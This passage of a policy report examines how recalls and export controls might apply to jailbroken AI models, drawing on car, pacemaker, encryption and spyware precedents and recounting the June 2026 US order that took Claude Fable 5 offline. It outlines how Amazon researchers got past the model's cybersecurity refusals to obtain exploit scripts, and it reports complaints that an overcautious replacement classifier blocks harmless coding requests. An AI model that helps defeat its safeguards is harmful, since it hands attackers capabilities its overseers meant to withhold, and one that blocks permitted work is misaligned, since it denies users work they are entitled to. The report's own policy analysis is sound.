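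Fiat Chrysler's safety committee decided that the cars had no "defect" in the legal sense, and the company recalled them out of caution. NHTSA closed its file without ruling on the point, so the case left open whether a security flaw that nobody has exploited can legally require a recall.

The pacemaker case began in August 2016, when Muddy Waters, an investment firm that stood to profit if St. Jude Medical's shares fell, published claims that hackers could interfere with the company's heart devices. The claims came from MedSec, a security company that had arranged to share the profits. St. Jude disputed the claims and sued for defamation, as The Washington Times (2017) recounts. CISA's advisory on the pacemakers (2017) later credited MedSec with finding real vulnerabilities.

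Morris (2017) reported in Fortune that hackers could have reprogrammed St. Jude's pacemakers, potentially putting patients' lives at risk. An attacker would have had to be within radio range. Abbott, which had bought St. Jude in January 2017, had an update ready in August, a year after the first public report of the flaw. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classed the update as a recall of about 465,000 devices, although patients did not have to return them. In Nextgov/FCW's *FDA alerts on pacemaker recall for cyber flaw* (2017), Josh Corman of the Atlantic Council called it the first such recall to affect implanted devices.

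The update took about three minutes to install at a clinic. According to the American Hospital Association (2017), the FDA advised doctors to discuss it at the patient's next regular visit and decide case by case. The FDA recommended against surgery to replace the devices and knew of no patients harmed by the flaws. Its caution made sense because the update had its own risk. Based on earlier updates, the FDA estimated a 0.003% chance that a device would completely stop working, or about 14 failures if all 465,000 patients had the update.

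Five years later, in December 2022, Congress passed a law on the security of new medical devices that can connect to the internet. Companies that want to sell such a device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing its security flaws, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure. They must also be able to supply patches and must list the device's software components. The FDA can refuse an application that doesn't meet these requirements. The law generally doesn't cover devices already on the market, such as the recalled pacemakers, unless the manufacturer applies for approval of a changed version.

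### Export controls on encryption

In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Officials worried that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide messages from American intelligence agencies. Companies that wanted to sell abroad often limited their products to 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and an attacker could feasibly try them all even then. Each extra bit doubles the work.

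Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised. The State Department told him he needed an export licence for both his academic paper and his program, though it later dropped its claim over the paper. He sued in February 1995. The appeals court's opinion, *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (9th Cir. 1999), describes the export rules. Putting an encryption program on the internet counted as exporting it if foreigners could download it, and so did giving it to a foreign national inside the United States. The same program needed a licence on a floppy disk but not on paper. Officials could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline for deciding, and no court could review the final decision.

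Two of the three judges held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. They reasoned that programmers write source code partly for other people to read. The dissenting judge considered the code mainly a tool for encrypting data. The ruling set no lasting precedent, because the court withdrew it to hear the case again and the government loosened the rules before the new hearing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but lost in 2003 because he no longer had standing to sue.

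The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell encryption of any strength to non-government customers abroad, usually after a technical review. It also let anyone post open-source encryption code online after notifying the government. Exports to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained illegal, but posting code where people in those countries could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to them.

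By then the controls had largely failed to keep encryption inside the United States. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP had spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a newer version from printed books, which the rules let people export. The software industry had also complained for years about losing foreign customers, so the lawsuit was only one reason for the change.

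The controls slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, but they also harmed security in the long term because many servers kept supporting the weakened export versions after the rules had changed. In 2015 and 2016 researchers published three attacks that exploited this support. When the last was announced, about a third of all servers for encrypted websites were vulnerable, and the computing for a full attack cost about $440.

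### Export controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use technology. In December 2013 the group, which then had 41 members, added controls related to "intrusion software", which gets past a device's protections to extract data or take control. Companies were selling such software to governments that used it against dissidents. France and the UK had proposed the controls because of human rights concerns, according to EFF (2015) and other groups that commented on the US version.

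The controls covered the systems that create, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. The control on technology caused most of the trouble, because someone who explains a serious flaw to the maker of the affected software may also be explaining how to write an attack.

The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed strict American export rules. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and officials would by default have refused licences for products that exploited flaws unknown to the software's maker. The draft covered tools that companies use to test their own networks, as well as "proprietary research" on vulnerabilities.

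Security researchers objected strongly to the draft. Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, told the Commerce Department that it was vague and overbroad and would directly affect his research. EFF (2015) warned that officials could apply it to phone jailbreaking and the reporting of flaws, which the UK's version did not cover. Privacy International disagreed in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), arguing that the controls did not restrict research into software exploits or even their sale, but the draft's own description of its scope favors the critics.

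After receiving almost 300 comments, the US government dropped the draft and renegotiated the international text. The changes agreed in December 2017 exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The revised US rule, *Information Security Controls* (Federal Register, 2021), allows exports to most destinations without an individual licence, unless the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the product on a computer system without its owner's authorisation. Sales to many foreign governments also face tighter limits.

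The revised rule took effect in March 2022, according to Mayer Brown's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Used for Malicious Cyber Activity* (2022), more than eight years after the original agreement. Other countries had acted sooner, but the trade in spyware continued. Export licensing can't stop sales that the government issuing the licenses wants to allow. Israel, for example, which follows the Wassenaar lists but is not a member, approved foreign sales of Pegasus, the phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group.

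### Attempts to keep flaws secret

People were arguing about whether to publish security flaws long before computers. Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American locksmith, came to London for the Great Exhibition of 1851 and opened a Chubb "detector" lock in about 25 minutes. Chubb had designed it to jam if anyone tried to pick it. Hobbs then spent about 51 hours over 16 days opening a lock that the Bramah company had displayed in its shop window for decades, with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could open it.

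Bramah paid but complained that the test was unrealistic because no burglar could work undisturbed for so long. Developers can make a similar point about researchers who attack a model without any risk of losing their accounts. Other critics thought that discussing the weaknesses of locks would help thieves. The reply in an 1853 book on locks, which Hobbs helped write, was that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than the book could teach them. Hobbs was in London to sell his employer's rival lock, so he profited from the publicity. But the public learned that two trusted products were weaker than advertised, and Chubb improved its design.

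In 2008 the Dutch company NXP asked a court to keep secret a flaw that researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands had found in its Mifare Classic chip. The researchers had worked out how to clone cards that used the chip. Manufacturers had sold more than a billion of these chips, for uses that included London's Oyster travel card and many office building passes. The chip's encryption relied on a 48-bit key and a secret design, and it gave little protection once the researchers had reconstructed the design.

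The researchers warned the Dutch government and NXP in March and planned to publish their paper in October. NXP sued to stop publication, but in July a court in Arnhem refused to block it, citing freedom of expression and finding that any damage would come mainly from NXP's sale of a flawed chip. The paper appeared on schedule. London began issuing Oyster cards with a stronger chip about a year later, but replacing the old cards and readers around the world took much longer.

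Other courts have been more willing to intervene. In 2013, at Volkswagen's request, the High Court in London temporarily barred Flavio Garcia, one of the Mifare researchers, and his colleagues from publishing a paper on a chip that stops thieves from starting a car. The paper came out two years later with one sentence removed. A delay like this can help if the maker uses it to replace the product, though car makers can't easily replace a chip in millions of vehicles.

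These cases support publishing flaws in general terms more than publishing working jailbreaks. A thief who had read about Hobbs still needed his tools and much of his skill, whereas anyone can paste a working prompt into a chatbot. AI developers can also arrange secrecy more easily than NXP could. The Arnhem court refused to block publication for NXP, but the main weapons bounties bind participants to secrecy through non-disclosure agreements.

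### Whether a recall can work for a hosted model

The developer of a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's own servers, avoids the slowest part of a recall because it can update the model for every user at once. Fiat Chrysler, by contrast, had dealt with only 38% of its recalled cars after three months. The developer can also put a new classifier in front of the model while it works on retraining, much as Sprint blocked the port before most owners had updated their cars.

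But Sprint could close the port because drivers didn't need it. A jailbreak reaches the model through the same channel as ordinary requests, so a classifier has to tell the two apart and will block some harmless requests. As with the pacemaker update, a regulator would have to weigh the harm from the fix against the harm from the flaw.

The idea of a known defect is also harder to apply to language models. NHTSA could identify the open port and check whether a car still had it. If any vulnerability to jailbreaks counts as a defect, every current model is defective and no repair will satisfy the regulator. If the defect is only the reported prompt, the developer can block it and remain exposed to similar ones. A workable rule would need a measurable threshold between these extremes, such as a minimum number of hours that experts must spend to find a universal jailbreak. A few flaws fit the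 ordinary idea of a defect, including the configuration mistakes that let some content bypass OpenAI's moderation in 2025.

A jailbreak fix may not last either. A Jeep with the update stays protected against the attack that Miller and Valasek used, but rewording a prompt can often defeat a patched classifier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic about blocking whole classes of jailbreaks, but the supporting experiments didn't include attackers who adapted to the new defence.

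A government could instead order the developer to withdraw the model until it is safer. O'Brien, Ee and Williams argued in *Deployment Corrections* (2023) that developers should prepare for this by keeping control over access to their models, so that they can quickly restrict them or shut them down. CNAS also lists closing public access as a possible response to the most serious jailbreaks. Withdrawing a hosted model is technically easy and doesn't require a lasting repair. However, honest users lose access too, and the developer may have no clear test to pass before restoring the model.

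Neither a recall nor a withdrawal reaches the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Where an export boundary would run

Export controls are easier to enforce on a hosted model than they were on encryption software. Once Zimmermann's program was online, anyone could copy it and pass it on. A hosted model's parameters stay on the company's servers, and foreign users have to connect to them, so the company can refuse new accounts from particular countries and close existing ones.

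Users can still get around location-based restrictions by routing their traffic through another country, buying access from a reseller or stealing an account. A rule that also covers foreign nationals inside the United States, as the encryption rules did, would be even harder to follow, because a company can't tell a user's citizenship from an internet address. A company that can't check nationality might have to close the model to everyone to comply.

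A jailbreak can cross a border even more easily than encryption software because it may be only a few sentences long. Controlling access to the model would keep some foreigners from using the jailbreak but would not stop domestic attackers. Once a developer has released a model's parameters, export controls can't recover the copies, much as they can't recover encryption code that someone has posted online.

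The US government evidently thought export controls could work when it applied them to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A supporter could argue that even imperfect controls give defenders time, which may be valuable if the dangerous ability will soon be common anyway. Export controls on encryption did delay the spread of strong products for several years. But they also left weaknesses in web security that lasted until 2016, so a delay can do more harm than it first appears.

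Any such control would also need an exemption like the one security researchers won in 2017. The UK's AI Security Institute tests American models and sends the jailbreaks it finds to the models' developers. If each exchange required a licence, the control would slow some of the people best at finding the flaws.

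## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department placed the model under export controls because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic shut it off for everyone that night and brought it back on 1 July. The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model in wide public use, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

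### Amazon's warning

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The administration then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic is contesting in court.

Officials also worried about who could use the less restricted Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the government approved a list of 111 organisations for access, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

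Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 soon after its release. Its researchers found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Jassy told Bessent the researchers had obtained information useful in cyberattacks. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy also raised concerns about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

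Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. It is therefore uncertain whether Amazon volunteered the warning or, as one of Politico's sources said, the government had asked for its opinion of the model. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

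### The order

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got on 12 June. An unnamed senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". An unnamed source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models and didn't explain the threat. Politico's report, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but didn't commit to pulling the model.

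The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. It also threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users, including Americans.

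News reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Bloomberg reported in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) that the letter gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters reported in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Both accounts could be true if Lutnick named a danger without giving evidence for it. Anthropic said the letter lacked specific details and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally.

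### What the technique obtained

Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty expert, was one of the few outsiders who had seen Amazon's report when the argument began. Anthropic had sent her a copy. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code they had planted flaws in. Fable 5 refused their first request. They got past the refusal and, after several manual steps, obtained scripts for testing whether a repair worked.

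Anthropic later gave a slightly more serious description, saying that Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and had written code showing how to exploit one of them. Moussouris and Anthropic may be describing the same output, since a script can test a fix by trying to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, this output gave users almost no capability that weaker models didn't already provide.

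The only source for these results is the company, which wanted its model back online and had recently filed to go public. It didn't say how many attempts each model needed. Moussouris agrees that other capable models can do this work, as do dozens of security professionals who signed an open letter against the order. Their support is useful but limited, because Moussouris acknowledged that her co-signers hadn't yet read Amazon's report.

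The tests also don't show what the technique might get a model to do on harder tasks. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but the company hasn't published a test of that claim.

### The government's case

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so in Sacks' view a flaw in Fable's safeguards could give the public a cyberweapon. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a weapon.

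Sacks was repeating what he had heard from people inside and outside government, and "refused" is harsher than Politico's account, in which Amodei asked for more time. But Sacks's argument about the model has some merit. Anthropic itself had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release without safeguards. An official who heard three days after the launch that those safeguards had failed couldn't easily tell whether the failure was small.

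Other officials mainly criticised Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. In Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames the company's reaction. According to We Got This Covered, a White House official told Politico that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings. That would confirm that the technique worked, which Anthropic doesn't dispute, but not that the output was unusually dangerous.

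Suspected Chinese access to Mythos may have been another motive. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials believed a group linked to China had gained access to the model, but Semafor couldn't establish which group or how the White House knew. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. If suspected access was a major reason for the order, blocking Amazon's technique would not have resolved the concern, because the group was supposedly already using Mythos.

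The government's explanations also changed. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that on the day of the order, an official said Commerce had acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, S&P Global (2026) reports. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's original and revised safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have reached that view only after the order, and the public account of it comes from Anthropic.

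### Objections to the order

Anthropic argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied to every company, "essentially halt all new model deployments". That follows if any jailbreak justifies a recall, since testers at the UK's AI Security Institute had broken every system they had tried. But officials had a narrower rule in mind. They told Axios that other companies' models weren't a comparable threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached, and that future models at that level would have to go through the administration before release. Under that rule, weaker models with similar flaws could stay on sale. Moussouris expected many models to match Mythos within months, in which case Anthropic's objection would soon apply to much of the industry.

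The security professionals who signed the open letter disputed the rule itself. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their view that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so. They noted that Commerce hadn't restricted OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar help. Their view is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 does such work better than any other model. Anthropic had a commercial reason to emphasise the model's strength, and the signatories wanted to keep using it.

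Moussouris also argued that nobody could fix the behaviour in Amazon's report without making the model worse at defence, because people repairing software need the same help. She had spent years renegotiating the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software and thought the order repeated their mistake. The signatories also criticised the launch, but for the opposite reason to Sacks. They said Fable 5's safeguards were so sensitive that security workers were joking about them on the first day.

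Legal critics questioned whether using a chatbot counts as an export at all. Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies several weaknesses:

- The regulation Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but the order applied to foreign nationals from everywhere.
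- Giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" technology or source code. A Fable 5 user gets answers and never sees the model's parameters or code.
- The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a practice known as distillation that Anthropic has itself warned about. But the Review's essay points out that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules don't treat giving such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The government's case would be stronger where it concerns Anthropic employees who work directly with the parameters. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, arguing among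 other things that the law protects Fable 5's output as informational material.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked the department what technical tests lay behind the order, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and said the law didn't require them to. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export limits, questioned whether hostility to Anthropic had influenced the decision. Sacks denied that the order had any connection with the company's earlier disputes.

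Foreign politicians drew a different lesson, because their countries had lost access over a dispute they had no part in. Nolan quotes a British MP as saying that UK hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. French politicians called for AI that another government couldn't switch off. If more countries build or adopt their own models for that reason, future American export controls will affect fewer users.

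### The repair and the return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by 14 June, but talks stalled two days later. Press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan said officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. By 18 June, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint method for judging when a jailbreak was dangerous.

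| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to a few trusted partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Approved for listed US organisations |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| 1 July | Back for users worldwide | Available to a set of US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

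Mythos 5 returned first, despite its weaker safeguards. That makes sense if officials cared mainly about who used the models, because they could approve each organisation by name. Many of the approved organisations run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also let their foreign employees use the model. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

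Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 and says it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may give some information but not enough to help an attacker. Anthropic didn't publish the number of attempts behind the 99% figure or say how well the classifier handles variations, which often defeat patches. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't clear which changes had persuaded officials to withdraw the controls.

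The new classifier also made Fable 5 less useful for routine coding and debugging, because it blocked more harmless requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic didn't say how many more. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 and other models could find the same flaws and write the same exploit code, so the classifier closed a gap in Fable 5's safeguards, but attackers could still get this output from other models. In July Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that held back defenders while their adversaries kept working.

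### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's letter lifting the controls said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, and to work with the government on protocols for them, according to a Reuters report carried by techpartner.news, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the company would report malicious activity to the government.

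Anthropic says it will give designated agencies early access to any new model that significantly advances abilities that matter for national security, and to the model's safeguards. Its staff will help the agencies run tests. The company will also tell the government about significant jailbreaks, let officials test the fixes, share its reports on misuse before publishing them, and provide computing power for government research.

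It is hard to tell how much of this resulted from the order. Anthropic had worked with US agencies on testing for nearly two years and described the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. It had also given the government advance notice of Fable 5's release, according to a source close to the company, and officials hadn't objected. The firmer promises on jailbreak reports and early access to safeguards could still help officials judge the next warning before it becomes a crisis, although Anthropic did not promise a model that nobody could jailbreak.

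### Deciding without an agreed measure

Anthropic and the government judged the jailbreak by different standards. Anthropic looked at what the technique had produced and found little new, while officials considered what the model could do without its safeguards and treated any way around them as serious. Anthropic could be right about the output and the government could still have reason to worry, because they had no agreed test for how much further the technique could go.

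With a severity scale like the one Anthropic drafted afterwards, officials would at least have known what to test. Within days, CAISI could have tried the technique on tasks that weaker models can't do and checked whether it worked in other areas of hacking. Strong action would have been justified if the results were bad for Anthropic, but otherwise a worldwide shutdown would have been hard to defend. Instead, the company withdrew the model first and then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with officials and Amazon.

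Even a good scale couldn't have repaired officials' trust in Anthropic or shown them whether a Chinese group had Mythos. They might also have wanted the model offline during the tests, since a serious jailbreak can do harm in a few days. A scale would therefore need accompanying rules for the testing period, such as sending all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model while leaving the rest of the service running.

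If the government acts without such rules, companies may also become less willing to share what they find. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that developers might become less open with the government about their models. A company that tests a partner's model has a similar reason not to report problems early if a report can take the product off the market within a day. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety.

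Kessler viewed the precedent more favourably. He told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't share powerful models with the government before release. The companies had much less guidance on how serious a jailbreak must be for the bureau to use those tools again.

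## Laws and government programmes that now cover jailbreaks

EU law requires developers of the most powerful models to test them against attackers and to report serious harm, and the European Commission can have a model taken off the market. China requires public chatbots to pass a refusal test before launch. The US and UK governments rely mainly on voluntary agreements, although California and New York have passed binding laws. No law in force in any of these four jurisdictions sets a minimum amount of time or money that jailbreaking a model must take.

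### Federal programmes in the United States

President Trump signed the main federal policy, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process for models with advanced hacking abilities:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models".
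2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose which partners get early access.

The order never mentions jailbreaks. Its benchmark measures what a model can do, so two equally capable models would score the same even if one had much weaker safeguards. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finished the testing framework by its August deadline. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't easily tell whether the testers also attack the safeguards.

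The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. That limit applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves departments' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls to impose something very like a licence on Fable 5 without contradicting the order.

Another part of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies that volunteer. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and helps to distribute patches. It would help with cases like the PHP flaws, which several teams found at about the same time using AI tools. The order doesn't assign anyone to handle reports of jailbreaks, which are weaknesses in the AI system itself. Anthropic has promised to join the clearinghouse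 and to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, but it lists these as separate activities.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tests safeguards. It had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also tests models from developers with no such agreement. In September 2025 it found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. But CAISI can't compel a company to hand over an unreleased model, delay a launch or fix a model.

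The most recent federal arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September. It commits the companies to internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor to check them and an independent board committee to oversee the work (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to the following dates.

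| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form a safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The accord sets no penalty for companies that miss a date and no deadline for the audits. The auditors are supposed to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A jailbroken model doesn't, so an auditor could reasonably test for jailbreaks. But each company sets its own internal standards, and an auditor could confirm that a classifier is running without finding out how long an expert would need to get past it.

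Prosecutors may take these voluntary steps into account. On 3 December the Justice Department issued guidance for judging the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. Officials highlighted independent testing and controls on agents, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). The guidance matters only once a company is under investigation, but a company that skipped testing would then find its compliance programme harder to defend.

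### California, New York and federal pre-emption

California's SB 53 is the first American state law on the most powerful models. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These companies must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes these as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state doesn't prescribe any particular safeguard, so how much the law requires of a company depends on how specific its promises are. A company that promises to red-team its classifiers before each release, for example, breaks the law if it doesn't.

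The law also excludes information a model provides if people can get it in much the same form elsewhere (Mayer Brown, 2025). Anthropic similarly gives its lowest severity rating to jailbreaks that provide no capability gain. If Anthropic's tests of the June bypass were right, California would have had little reason to treat it as a catastrophic risk.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists among these incidents a catastrophic risk that materialises and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also includes the theft of a model's parameters if this leads to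 death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.

A jailbreak doesn't fit any of these categories until an attacker uses it to cause mass casualties or enormous damage. The state might therefore not learn about a universal jailbreak until then, unless the developer chose to report it sooner.

The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to the statute as reproduced by CounselStack. Members of the public can also submit reports, so someone who found a jailbreak behind a serious incident wouldn't have to rely on the developer to report it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The state's first annual summary, with companies' names removed, is due by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips'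 *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

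The bill that New York's legislature originally passed would have covered jailbreaks better. It required developers to report a critical failure of technical controls if the failure was clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt yet. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons would probably have met that test. New York later moved toward California's definitions, which made the two states' rules more consistent but removed much of this early warning.

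Congress may override both laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also override state laws, but it would let the federal government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on developers (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Overriding state laws without a federal replacement would remove the only binding American rules written for these models.

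The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against a different kind of law, Colorado's rules on discrimination by algorithms (Pillsbury, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differences between states to continue but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act deals with jailbreaks in two places. The first, Article 15, covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. These systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses, including through inputs designed to make the model produce errors. Many jailbreaks fit that description. However, the article requires only an "appropriate" level of security and leaves the details to technical standards.

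Article 15 was due to apply from August 2026. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states backed postponing it to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

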